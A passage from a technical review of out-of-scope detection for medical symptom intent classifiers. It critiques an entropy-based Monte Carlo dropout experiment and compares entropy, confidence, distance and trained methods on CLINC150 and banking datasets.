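| "please alert me when my iphone battery falls below 30" | 2.134 | neck pain | no |
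| "what is the warranty on my microwave" | 2.302 | skin issue | no |

Neither publication gives the base of the logarithm. Software usually defaults to natural logarithms, so the calculations below assume nats unless bits are specified.

Any threshold between 0.507 and 1.057 separates these ten examples perfectly. But the shoulder sentence has an entropy of only 0.055, which means the classifier gave muscle pain a probability of at least 0.99. A sentence that a human reader finds ambiguous can therefore have very low entropy.

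### What two averages leave open

Aftab proposes a safety monitor that acts when entropy exceeds a single threshold, but does not specify the threshold. Neither publication reports a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or an AUROC (the chance that a random out-of-scope utterance scores higher than a random in-scope one). The thesis describes the separation as "statistically significant" but does not report a test. With 1,000 utterances in each group, even a small difference between the means could be significant, so significance would not show how much the two groups overlap.

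The means do set some limits on the error rates. Entropy cannot be negative, so if 10% of in-scope utterances had scored above 1 nat, they alone would have pushed the mean above 0.098. For the out-of-scope queries, the limit comes from the maximum score, log 25, which is 3.22 nats. If a share q of them scored at or below a threshold t, the mean could be at most qt + (1 − q) log 25. Since the mean was 2.025, the miss rate must satisfy:

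q ≤ (log 25 − 2.025) / (log 25 − t)

| Threshold (nats) | False alarms, at most | Misses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% |

These are worst cases, and the true rates are probably much lower. Aftab plotted all the utterances and describes the in-scope ones as a compact cluster, with the out-of-scope ones in a distinct region. All five random out-of-scope examples also scored above 1 nat. That would happen only about 3% of the time if half of such queries scored below 1 nat, but about a third of the time if 20% did, and a clinic would want to know about a miss rate that high. Aftab published the code, so another researcher could rerun the experiment and count the errors.

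### Softmax confidence fell as well

Aftab's case for entropy rests on the claim that softmax confidence is unsafe because a network can give a very high probability to nonsense. The thesis's plot gives little support for this claim in the classifier tested. The out-of-scope queries have markedly lower confidence as well as higher entropy, so a simple confidence cut-off might have caught them too.

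In the ten examples, a rule that flagged any confidence (the highest averaged probability) of 0.82 or below would have caught all five out-of-scope questions and rejected at most one symptom description. With 25 intents, the lowest out-of-scope entropy, 1.057 nats, is possible only if the confidence is 0.82 or less, and the limits for the other four out-of-scope questions are lower still. Among the in-scope examples, the vertigo sentence must have had a confidence of at least 0.79, and the other four at least 0.89. If the scores are in bits instead, a confidence cut-off of 0.885 would have separated all ten examples correctly.

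Those probabilities are averages over 100 passes, while an ordinary classifier makes one. Aftab does not specify whether the plot shows single-pass or averaged confidence, and neither publication gives detection results for a single pass. The experiment therefore cannot show that Monte Carlo dropout was needed either. Separating the effects of entropy and dropout would require comparing four scores on the same utterances: confidence and entropy, each from one pass and from 100.

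Wu and colleagues compared these scores on CLINC150 and found that dropout averaging closed most of the gap between confidence and entropy. If the York classifier behaves similarly, entropy adds little to the averaged confidence it already produces. Aftab and colleagues rejected ensembles because they require too much computation, but did not report how long their own 100 passes took.

Aftab concludes in the thesis that the results show "calibrated uncertainty" can serve as a safety control, but does not report how well the classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. The experiment therefore supports a claim about average entropy but did not test calibration.

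### Dropout did not make the predictions uniform

Aftab attributes the high out-of-scope scores to the high dropout rate. The network has learned so many redundant features for familiar symptoms that the 30% of units left on usually produce the same prediction. For an unfamiliar sentence, each thinned network produces a different prediction, and Aftab concludes that the average of these predictions is "very close to uniform".

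The measured entropy does not support this. The mean of 2.025 is 63% of the maximum, which a uniform prediction would reach, or 44% if the scores are in bits. The exponential of an entropy in nats gives the number of equally likely intents that would produce it, which for the mean is 7.6 out of 25. The microwave question, which had the highest entropy of the five examples, corresponds to about ten intents, and the wifi question to fewer than three.

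The passes cannot have been independent random guesses either. If each of the 100 passes had put all its probability on a randomly chosen intent, the entropy of the averaged distribution would have been about 3.1 nats. The network must have favoured some symptoms over others even when the input was about casinos and phone batteries.

A threshold near the maximum, say 90% of log 25, would have missed all five examples, though a developer who believed the uniform account might expect it to catch most unrelated questions. The account may still be partly right, since disagreement between passes probably raised the scores. Aftab could have tested this by repeating the experiment at several dropout rates, or by splitting the entropy into mutual information and the average entropy of the passes.

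Aftab also attributes higher entropy to words near the borders between symptom clusters, which appear in a two-dimensional map of the network's word representations, but does not measure this link. It could explain high entropy for a vague symptom, but it explains the everyday questions poorly. Words such as "wifi" and "casino" probably never occur in the symptom data, so the network never learned where to place them. Part of the high entropy may simply come from unknown vocabulary.

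### Everyday questions are the easy case

All five published out-of-scope examples are far from medicine. They are everyday questions and commands, whereas the symptom training data consist largely of first-person complaints with a different vocabulary. Because subject, style and vocabulary all change together, the experiment cannot show which of them raised the entropy. When a patient reports an unsupported symptom, only the intent changes. For example, "My gums have been bleeding" fits none of the 25 intents, but it has the form of an ordinary complaint and most of its words are familiar.

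Aftab justifies the queries as simulating a user who asks a clinical system a non-medical question. Users do this, and the queries are a reasonable test of it. But the 2022 paper introduces the problem with a patient who asks a COVID symptom checker about diabetes. Aftab describes a riskier use in a blog post for the research network ETN-SAS, *Why computing uncertainty is important in Deep Learning* (2022), where the classifier answers a hospital telephone line and assigns each caller to a clinician. If it fails to flag an unsupported symptom, the caller could end up with the wrong clinician, which is more serious than missing a question about a microwave warranty. The experiment did not measure how often entropy would prevent this.

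### Repeated sentences in the training and test sets

The in-scope results have a separate problem because the dataset can contain many recordings of the same sentence. According to the documentation in *Medical Speech Transcription and Intent*, a copy of the dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contributors first wrote phrases for a given symptom. In later jobs, contributors read the accepted phrases aloud.

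Another copy, *medical asr recording dataset* on Hugging Face, repeats many sentences. It has 5,328 training recordings and 1,333 test recordings. Hugging Face's viewer shows only 704 distinct sentences in the part on display, apparently the training set, which would mean an average of between seven and eight recordings per sentence. The two sets total 6,661 recordings, exactly the number of utterances in the York experiment. Aftab and colleagues evidently counted every recording as a separate utterance, and they don't describe removing duplicates.

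If the utterances were split at random, nearly every test sentence must also have been in the training set. For a test sentence with seven other recordings, the chance that all seven also landed in the test set is about two in a million. Some sentences may have far fewer recordings than others. But even if the collection had about 704 sentences, with one recording for almost all of them and the remaining recordings spread over a handful, only about a tenth of the test utterances would be of sentences missing from the training set.

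The accuracy of 99.4% therefore mostly measures how well the network memorised its training sentences. A model that had memorised them would score just as well, so the near-perfect scores don't support Aftab's view in the blog post that the model is not overfitting. According to the documentation, some labels are wrong and the data should be cleaned first. A classifier that had learned what the sentences mean would sometimes predict the right label where the recorded one is wrong, and this would count as an error. The network made only six errors in 1,000, so either wrong labels are very rare or it has memorised those too.

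Testing on sentences the network had trained on affects entropy as well as accuracy, and the effect on entropy matters more for a safeguard. The in-scope mean of 0.098 comes largely from such sentences. Patients will use their own words, which will probably produce higher entropy, so a threshold that appears to work in this experiment could cause many false alarms in use. Memorisation might also explain why the ambiguous shoulder sentence had such low entropy.

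Larson and colleagues guarded against this when they built CLINC150 by replacing duplicate queries and keeping all the in-scope queries from any one crowd worker in the same part of the dataset. Otherwise, the training and test data would have been unrealistically similar. The York researchers could have done something similar. Another copy of the symptom data, Hugging Face's *PaulMooney Medical ASR Data*, lists the sentence, symptom and speaker for each recording, so a developer can keep every repetition of a sentence on one side of the split.

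### The authors' limits and a stronger experiment

Aftab and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 out-of-scope queries is a fairly small sample and that the pattern might not hold for a very large one. They also call for research on how much data the method needs, and for a measure of data uncertainty, which arises from noise in the input. In the thesis, Aftab adds that the method needs validation on larger and more varied datasets. Aftab also describes general limits of the thesis prototypes, including that privacy rules made realistic conversations hard to obtain, testing took place offline, and no patients helped evaluate the systems.

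Sample size is the least serious of these limits. For example, a 10% miss rate measured on 1,000 queries would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testing more questions about wifi would narrow that margin, but it wouldn't show how the detector handles an unsupported symptom.

The existing dataset could provide a harder test. After removing the duplicates, a researcher could train the classifier on 24 of the 25 symptoms, treat utterances about the remaining one as out-of-scope, and repeat this for each symptom. If ear ache were left out, for example, every sentence about it would become an unsupported complaint in the same style as the supported ones. Some withheld symptoms would overlap with supported intents, as shoulder pain does with muscle pain, so a clinician would have to decide which sentences fit no supported intent.

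Better in-scope data would come from patients. *Can deep learning models understand natural language descriptions of patient symptoms* describes data from conversations in which an automated assistant called Dora followed up with patients after cataract surgery. The researchers trained and tested classifiers on separate groups of patients from three UK hospitals, with extra training data from members of the public. Two ophthalmologists independently assigned each utterance to one of 24 intents and then resolved their disagreements. The researchers tuned each model by cross-validation within the training data. They aimed to compare classifiers, so testing entropy on this data would also require utterances that fit none of the 24 intents.

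With either dataset, the researcher should fix the threshold on validation data and report false alarms and misses on the test set, separately for distant and near out-of-scope utterances. The same table should include softmax confidence and single-pass entropy, so a developer can see whether 100 passes are worth running. Training the classifier several times from different starting points would show how much the error rates vary between runs.

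## Choosing between entropy and other scores

Entropy is one of many scores a system can use to flag an utterance as out of scope. Some alternatives use the same probabilities, others use the logits or the network's internal representation of the sentence, and a few require a different network. On CLINC150, entropy detects out-of-scope queries slightly better than softmax confidence. Training the classifier differently, or giving it a better representation of sentences, has made a larger difference than changing the score.

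### Scores from the output layer

The simplest rival is softmax confidence, with 1 − max pᵢ as the score.

Yilmaz and Toraman (2022), in *D2U*, proposed measuring the distance from the prediction to the uniform distribution. They tried eight distances and mainly used cross-entropy, which for K intents is:

D = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

The minimum D2U score is log K, for a uniform prediction, so the system flags low values. Entropy weights each logarithm by its probability, so very unlikely intents hardly affect it. D2U weights all intents equally and therefore distinguishes an intent with probability 0.001 from one with probability 0.000001.

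The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Large logits give low energy, so the system flags high values. These are the scores for the three invented utterances from the first section:

| Utterance | Confidence | Entropy | D2U | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my knee has hurt since Tuesday" | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.86 | −5.03 |
| "can I move my appointment" | 0.37 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.20 |
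| "I need a new inhaler" | 0.96 | 0.18 | 2.70 | 0.96 |

An energy threshold of −3 would flag both out-of-scope requests and accept the knee complaint. The D2U score, like confidence and entropy, barely separates the inhaler request from the knee complaint.

Energy measures the overall logit level, which training doesn't directly control because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. The score therefore works only if familiar sentences happen to produce larger logits. There is some evidence that familiar inputs do this in image classifiers. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, found that the Dempster–Shafer score, K / (K + Σ exp(zᵢ)), which ranks inputs in the same order as energy, generally detected unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence.

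### Distance from the training utterances

Just before its output layer, a classifier represents each utterance as a list of numbers, h. Distance scores compare this representation with those of the training utterances. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average representation μ of each intent and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the training utterances vary around these averages:

M = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

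The covariance matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary utterances vary a lot. Suppose a new utterance differs from the nearest average by 2 in one direction. If the variance in that direction is 4, the score is 2²/4 = 1, but if it is 0.25, the score is 16. The method treats each intent as a single bell-shaped cloud, which may fit poorly if patients express the same complaint in several distinct ways.

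Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume a shape. The simplest uses the distance from h to its k-th nearest training utterance. The local outlier factor (LOF) also considers how tightly packed the neighbours are:

LOF(h) = average density around the k neighbours / density around h

Here density is one divided by the average distance to the k nearest points, with a correction that stops very small distances from dominating. An LOF near 1 is normal, and a much larger one suggests an outlier. For example, an utterance 0.5 away from its neighbours is unusual if those neighbours are 0.1 apart, giving an LOF of about 5, but ordinary if they are 0.5 apart. The plain nearest-neighbour distance would be 0.5 in both cases.

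These methods need access to the network's internals, and neighbour methods must also store and search the training representations. All of them fail if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar sentences the same representation. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) describes this problem, known as feature collapse. An intent classifier learns to keep only what separates its intents, so its representation of a sentence may already have lost the detail that makes the sentence out-of-scope.

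### Networks that keep track of distance

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on a sentence's distance from the boundaries between intents, not its distance from the training data. A sentence unlike anything in training can therefore get high confidence if it is far from every boundary. Liu and colleagues designed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) so that the classifier itself accounts for distance from the training data.

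They also proved that when a model has no information about an input's label, a uniform prediction minimises its worst-case loss for a broad family of loss functions. This gives a theoretical reason to want high entropy on unfamiliar input. The proof assumes that the true label could be the one that gives the highest loss, and they note that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one.

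SNGP makes two changes to a standard network:

1. It limits the size of the weights in the hidden layers (spectral normalisation), so that sentences with different meanings keep different representations.
2. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which returns a variance v along with the logits. The variance grows as the sentence moves away from the training data.

Each block in the hidden layers adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If each correction changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α of that distance, with α below 1, then n blocks preserve at least (1 − α)ⁿ of the original distance. This guarantee can be weak, since with α = 0.5 and 12 blocks the distance could still shrink to 1/4,096 of its original value. Lowering α preserves distance better but leaves the network less able to learn.

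The new output layer computes D random features of the representation, φ = √(2σ²/D) cos(b − Wh), where W and b are random numbers that stay fixed and σ² sets the scale. It learns only the weights that turn φ into logits. For a yes/no classifier, the variance is:

v = φᵀ Σ̂ φ, where Σ̂⁻¹ = I + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ

The sum is over the training utterances, and pₙ is the predicted probability for utterance n. Each training utterance reduces the variance for sentences with similar features, so the variance stays high for sentences unlike any of them. With several intents, a common approximation divides every logit by √(1 + πv/8) before softmax. If the inhaler request had a variance of 50, this scaling would raise its entropy from 0.18 to 1.00 nats. SNGP can therefore be used with an entropy threshold, and it needs only one pass per utterance.

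Spectral normalisation works only in networks built from such blocks. Zhang and colleagues avoid this restriction with DDAR, which compares each representation with a set of learned reference points.

### Training the classifier to be unsure

If a developer has some out-of-scope examples, the classifier can learn to spread its probability over the intents when it sees them. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, use this training loss:

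L = average of −log p(correct intent) over in-scope examples − α × average entropy over out-of-scope examples

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards high entropy on out-of-scope input. They set α to 1 and found that other values made little difference.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a phone without Bluetooth whose user says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The request shares most of its wording with supported commands, so an ordinary classifier may confidently assign it to one of them. Because such examples are expensive to collect, the researchers generate them. An autoencoder learns to compress utterances into numerical codes and turn these back into text. A generator then learns to produce codes that resemble real ones but yield sentences that a separate classifier cannot clearly match to any intent. The autoencoder can also learn from unlabelled user logs,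 which a clinic is more likely to have than labelled out-of-scope requests.

D2U can also be used as a training loss that minimises the distance between out-of-scope predictions and the uniform distribution. With cross-entropy as the distance, it corrects confident mistakes more strongly than an entropy penalty does. If an out-of-scope example has probability 0.999 on one of 25 intents, the D2U loss pushes the top logit down almost as hard as it can, while the entropy penalty barely changes the logits because entropy is almost flat with respect to them near certainty.

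Adding an out-of-scope class, as Larson and colleagues did, is simpler, but the classifier must then treat unrelated sentences as one category. Zheng and colleagues warn that a small collection of out-of-scope sentences cannot represent everything users might say, and that a large one unbalances the training data.

### CLINC150 results before 2025

Yilmaz and Toraman made the most direct comparison of entropy with other scores. They adapted BERT to CLINC150 and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. For the four scores without out-of-scope training, they used BERT classifiers trained in the same way and changed only the formula, so these results are like for like:

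| Method | Trained on out-of-scope examples? | AUROC | In-scope queries flagged when 90% of out-of-scope queries are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 0.953 | 9.3% |
| Softmax confidence at temperature 1,000 | no | 0.962 | 7.8% |
| Entropy | no | 0.959 | 8.0% |
| D2U score | no | 0.963 | 7.5% |
| Entropy penalty | yes | 0.973 | 6.5% |
| D2U training (best version) | yes | 0.977 | 3.9% |
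| Separate in-scope/out-of-scope classifier | yes | 0.856 | 48.6% |

Replacing confidence with entropy would prevent 13 false alarms per 1,000 in-scope queries, and replacing entropy with D2U would prevent another five. Confidence computed at a very high temperature does as well as either score, because it then depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit.

D2U does not consistently outperform entropy. Yilmaz and Toraman report that it did better on all six of their datasets, but they picked the best of the eight distances for each one. With cross-entropy as the distance on every dataset, D2U scored higher than entropy on four, by at most 0.006, and lower on the other two, by 0.006 and 0.010.

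The out-of-scope training examples were mostly Wikipedia sentences. The separate classifier did poorly on CLINC150 but reached 0.999 on a banking dataset, where it probably only had to distinguish banking from other subjects. A clinic that trained a detector on Wikipedia could get a similarly high score without learning whether the detector recognises a symptom the system doesn't support.

The TOP dataset of navigation and event requests is closer to what a clinic needs, because its unsupported requests came from the same collection as the supported ones. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.742 on this dataset. Training with the entropy penalty on real unsupported requests raised it to 0.965, and the best D2U training reached 0.975. The test requests came from the same source as the training requests, so new kinds of unsupported request would probably be harder to detect.

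AUROC can improve while decisions at a particular threshold get worse. On the HWU64 dataset, D2U training with cross-entropy raised the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.874, but F1 at the threshold chosen on validation data fell from 76.0 to 68.2.

Liu and colleagues also used BERT on CLINC150, with no out-of-scope training examples. They ran each method ten times, and Zhang and colleagues later added two more methods in the same set-up:

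| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.897 |
| DUQ (distance to the centre of each intent) | 0.917 |
| Spectral normalisation alone | 0.922 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.938 |
| Gaussian process layer alone | 0.941 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 |
| SNGP | 0.969 |
| DDAR with 256 reference points | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.973 |

Both parts of SNGP helped, and they helped more when combined. The difference between SNGP and the ordinary ensemble is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.01, so SNGP's main advantage is that it needs one network instead of several.

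Results from the two set-ups should not be combined into one ranking, because an ordinary BERT classifier scored 0.897 in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 0.953 in Yilmaz and Toraman's. That gap is much larger than the one between SNGP (0.969) and the D2U score (0.963), so the figures do not show which method is better.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods start from pretrained sentence encoders, often without retraining them, and put their effort into the boundary between in-scope and out-of-scope. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, combined several of these ideas in October 2025:

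1. Two encoders turn the utterance into numbers. One is a general-purpose encoder. The researchers adapted the other to unlabelled text by having it recover the meaning of sentences with missing words.
2. A small network with about 1.56 million trainable parameters combines the two and gives a probability to each known intent and to an out-of-scope class.
3. The out-of-scope training examples are questions from an unrelated reading-comprehension dataset, along with artificial points halfway or part of the way between utterances with different intents.
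4. The system flags an utterance if no known intent has a probability of at least 0.7.

DROID therefore still uses softmax confidence. What changed is the representation underneath it and the examples the network trains on.

*DROID* uses a different test from the AUROC comparisons above. It trains on 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's intents, counts the remaining intents and the dataset's own out-of-scope queries as out-of-scope, and reports F1 at one threshold.

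In July 2026, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, used a similar test for a distance method. It uses MiniLM, an encoder with 22 million parameters, without further training. The method splits the training utterances for each intent into two clusters, so an intent no longer has to form a single cloud. For each cluster, it computes a simplified Mahalanobis distance d that treats every dimension separately, and a radius r:

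r = mean distance of the cluster's training utterances + λ × their standard deviation

The system flags an utterance if d/r is above 1 for every cluster. A separate pair of models classifies the utterances that pass.

Each cell below gives the F1 for out-of-scope queries, followed by the average F1 for the known intents:

| Method | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
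| Softmax confidence | 59.3 / 51.0 | 63.7 / 72.8 | 63.9 / 83.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance over several layers | 84.9 / 49.4 | 62.3 / 61.6 | 51.3 / 72.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 92.0 / 77.8 | 87.6 / 83.8 | 82.8 / 87.2 |
| Out-of-scope class with artificial examples | 90.3 / 74.0 | 84.3 / 81.5 | 79.6 / 86.7 |
| DA-ADB (a learned boundary around each intent) | 93.2 / 79.6 | 90.1 / 85.6 | 86.0 / 88.4 |
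| DROID | 98.6 / 94.0 | 96.5 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 93.2 |
| Multi-cluster boundaries | 95.0 / 71.8 | 92.0 / 80.0 | 87.1 / 66.3 |

A system can get a high out-of-scope F1 on this test by flagging every query. With 25% of the intents known, 80% of the test queries are out-of-scope, so this approach would score about 89. It would score about 75 with half the intents known and about 58 with three quarters known. The Mahalanobis method scores lower than this at all three levels. That suggests its threshold is badly placed, but it is little evidence of how well the distance ranks queries.

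DROID leads by a large margin, but the comparison is uneven because most of the other methods use BERT and train without out-of-scope examples. Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned the threshold only on in-scope data, yet their validation set also contained 221 unrelated questions. Their data summary also lists, as training data, 11,200 utterances from intents that the text describes as held out. If the classifier trained on these utterances, the test was much too easy.

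Adapting the encoder appears to matter a great deal. On a banking dataset with 25% of the intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a generic one lowered known-intent F1 from 90.8 to 65.6 and out-of-scope F1 from 95.6 to 89.8. A clinic with many unlabelled transcripts could try the same adaptation.

The multi-cluster method detects more out-of-scope queries than DA-ADB, but with 75% of the intents known, its overall accuracy is only 79.8%, compared with 87.4% for DA-ADB. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak known-intent results to the models that classify accepted utterances, and suggest replacing them. The boundary may also reject too many known-intent utterances. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for CLINC150. If distances within a cluster are roughly normal, about 31% of the cluster's own training utterances lie outside that radius, although another cluster may accept some of them.

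Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with DROID. They split the data differently from Rashwan and colleagues, but most of their baseline figures are identical to those in *DROID*, so they probably did not rerun the baselines on their own split. They also used some out-of-scope examples to choose λ. Neither paper tested entropy, so their results show what better encoders and training examples can achieve, but not whether entropy would do better or worse than confidence when used with them.

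### Catching errors in medical texts

A separate line of research tests whether a score can catch the classifier's errors on in-scope input, such as when the 25-symptom classifier labels a shoulder complaint as muscle pain. "My gums have been bleeding" is out of scope for that classifier, so every label it could choose is wrong. A score may detect one of these kinds of error well and the other badly.

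Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of this kind in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. They predicted deaths from hospital notes, assigned one of 363 diagnoses to outpatient visits, and assigned any of 50 diagnosis codes to hospital records. They also used five small datasets on depression and anxiety. The system withheld up to half of its predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and the researchers measured how much the rest improved. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than withholding at random.

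| Task | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Monte Carlo dropout (best version) | Mahalanobis distance | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.49, dropout |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.47, hybrid |
| Multiple diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34, hybrid |

The −0.27 for entropy is almost certainly a mistake. Death prediction has only two classes, so entropy should have matched softmax confidence at 0.38. The two match on all five mental health datasets, which also have two classes. The paper wrongly describes low entropy as a sign of uncertainty, and a reversed sign would explain the negative result.

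The hybrid scores combine softmax confidence with a distance. For unfamiliar inputs, the original version ranks all cases by each score and adds the ranks:

U = (1 − α) × rank by distance + α × rank by softmax uncertainty

The hybrid method sets α using validation data and relies on softmax uncertainty alone for familiar inputs. On the outpatient data, withholding the most uncertain 40% of predictions raised accuracy by 15%. The hybrid beat softmax confidence by 0.07 on that dataset, but the researchers trained only one model on it, so they could not measure how much this difference varies between runs. On the mental health datasets, which cover 190 to 557 people each, results often varied more between runs than between methods.

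The outpatient result for Mahalanobis distance shows why the two tests need separate evaluation. An ambiguous record can lie in the middle of the training data, where its distance is low, while the model splits its probability between two diagnoses. A fluent complaint about an unsupported symptom could receive a confident prediction even though its representation is unusual.

Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, found that entropy gives some warning of errors on six English and French biomedical datasets. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one between 62% and 87% of the time across datasets and models. The dataset affected their results much more than the model did. Neither they nor Vazhentsev and colleagues tested out-of-scope input, so neither study is evidence that a system can recognise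 complaints outside its scope.

### Which score to use

Entropy is a reasonable starting point for a system that already has a classifier, because it takes almost no extra computation and works slightly better than softmax confidence on CLINC150. The developer should still record confidence for comparison, and energy too if the logits are available. If confident errors remain, a distance score may catch some that entropy cannot. Real unsupported requests from the clinic's own logs are probably more useful than a new formula, because the developer can use them to test the scores and train the classifier.

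| Method | Extra computation per utterance | Out-of-scope examples for training | Access needed | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | No | Probabilities | Ignores how the remaining probability is spread |
| Entropy | Negligible | No | Probabilities | Misses confident errors; flags ambiguous in-scope sentences |
| D2U score | Negligible | No | Probabilities | Misses confident errors |
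| Entropy with Monte Carlo dropout | Often 10 to 100 passes | No | Control of dropout | Passes may agree on a wrong intent |
| Entropy with an ensemble | Often five networks | No | Ability to train several networks | Cost of training and storage |
| Energy | Negligible | No | Logits | Training does not directly control the logit level |
| Mahalanobis distance | One distance per intent | No | Internal representation | Assumes one cloud per intent; feature collapse |
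| Nearest neighbours or LOF | Search of stored utterances | No | Internal representation and training data | Memory use; feature collapse |
| SNGP | One pass with a modified output layer | No | Ability to change and retrain the network | Loose guarantee that distances survive |
| Entropy penalty or D2U training | None beyond the score | Yes, real or generated | Ability to retrain | May miss kinds of request absent from training |
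| Out-of-scope class | Negligible | Yes, real or generated | Ability to retrain | One class must cover unrelated requests |

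## Why out-of-scope sentences close to supported intents are missed

Ordinary training teaches an intent classifier to distinguish between supported intents, but not to recognise a complaint that belongs to none of them. If an unsupported complaint shares its wording with one intent, the classifier can label it confidently, with entropy as low as for a supported request. In experiments with banking requests, the same threshold missed about two to seven times as many out-of-scope utterances close to supported intents as distant ones.

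### What the classifier has no reason to learn

Suppose a very simple classifier adds up a weight for each word to get its logits. These weights are invented, and any word not listed has a weight of zero for every intent:

| Word | Knee pain | Headache | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knee" | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "hurt" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "numb" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "knee" has a large weight because it appears in training only when a patient reports knee pain. "Hurt" appears with all three complaints, so it separates them poorly. "Numb" never appears, so the classifier has learned nothing about it. Three utterances then give these illustrative results:

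| Utterance | Probabilities (knee, head, cough) | Entropy (nats, maximum 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| "my knee has hurt since Tuesday" | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.15 |
| "my knee has gone numb since Tuesday" | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.18 |
| "what is the warranty on my microwave" | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 nats flags the microwave question as out of scope but misses the sentence about the numb knee. The dialogue manager then asks about pain, and the numbness may never be recorded.

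More training data of the same kind would not help, because further sentences about knees, heads and coughs would only reinforce "knee" as a reliable sign of knee pain. Monte Carlo dropout is also unlikely to help much. Any version of the network that performs well relies on the same clue, so its predictions tend to agree across passes.

The classifier's features determine how close a sentence is to an intent, and this may differ from what a clinician considers similar. "My gums have been bleeding" is a medical complaint, but it contains none of the weighted words, so this classifier would give it the maximum entropy. If the system also had an intent for bleeding wounds, the classifier could confidently assign the same sentence to that intent because it contains the word "bleeding".

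Real classifiers also use context, and a network pretrained on general text probably represents "numb" and "hurt" differently. But training on the intents can erase such differences (the feature collapse described earlier). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this with images. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its internal representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from those representations, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Entropy depends on the same representations, so it cannot recover a difference missing from them.

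### Building a test from withheld intents

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, pointed out that the usual test data made this problem hard to see. They checked whether 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries related to two of its subject areas, banking and credit cards. Only four related to banking and none to credit cards, so the standard test for a banking assistant consists almost entirely of requests unrelated to banking.

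The researchers created out-of-scope sentences close to supported intents by withholding some of the intents. Each of the two subject areas has 15 intents, and they removed five that closely resembled some of the other ten. In banking, for example, they withheld questions about when a bill is due but kept questions about how much is owed. They also withheld 27 of the 77 intents in Banking77, a dataset of detailed banking intents, but chose these at random.

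They then trained five pretrained language models, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on the remaining intents, with only five or ten examples of each. The classifiers flagged an utterance if its softmax confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers set separate thresholds for near and general out-of-scope queries, choosing each on development data to maximise the sum of in-scope accuracy and the share of out-of-scope utterances caught.

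In nine of the 20 comparisons on the two CLINC150 subject areas, in-scope accuracy was identical for both kinds of query, which suggests that the threshold was too. Those cases allow a direct comparison. The table gives four of them, with false-alarm rates calculated from the reported precision and the size of the test sets:

| Classifier and subject | Examples per intent | False alarms | Near requests missed | General requests missed |
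|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, banking | 5 | 15% | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| BERT, banking | 5 | 24% | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT, credit cards | 5 | 25% | 23.5% | 4.5% |
| BERT, banking | 10 | 22% | 12.5% | 3.2% |

The RoBERTa classifier missed 3% of unsupported general queries but more than a fifth of unsupported requests about banking. A bank that tested it only on general queries would have underestimated how often it misses unsupported banking requests.

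Reducing misses increases false alarms. With ten examples per intent, RoBERTa caught 86% of the out-of-scope banking requests close to supported intents, but the threshold it needed also rejected about 23% of supported requests. For general out-of-scope queries, it caught 96% while rejecting about 9% of supported requests. Banking77 was harder still, because its 50 remaining intents resemble each other. With the threshold set for out-of-scope requests close to those intents, RoBERTa labelled only 59.7% of in-scope utterances correctly, counting every false alarm as an error.

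These figures are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers tuned the threshold on other examples of the intents they had withheld, which a clinic cannot do for a complaint it has not anticipated. On the other hand, the detectors had only five or ten training examples per intent, and a mature system would have more. But when Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the available in-scope data, the problem remained, and the model's confidence on out-of-scope requests close to supported intents rose.

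### Shared keywords are only part of the cause

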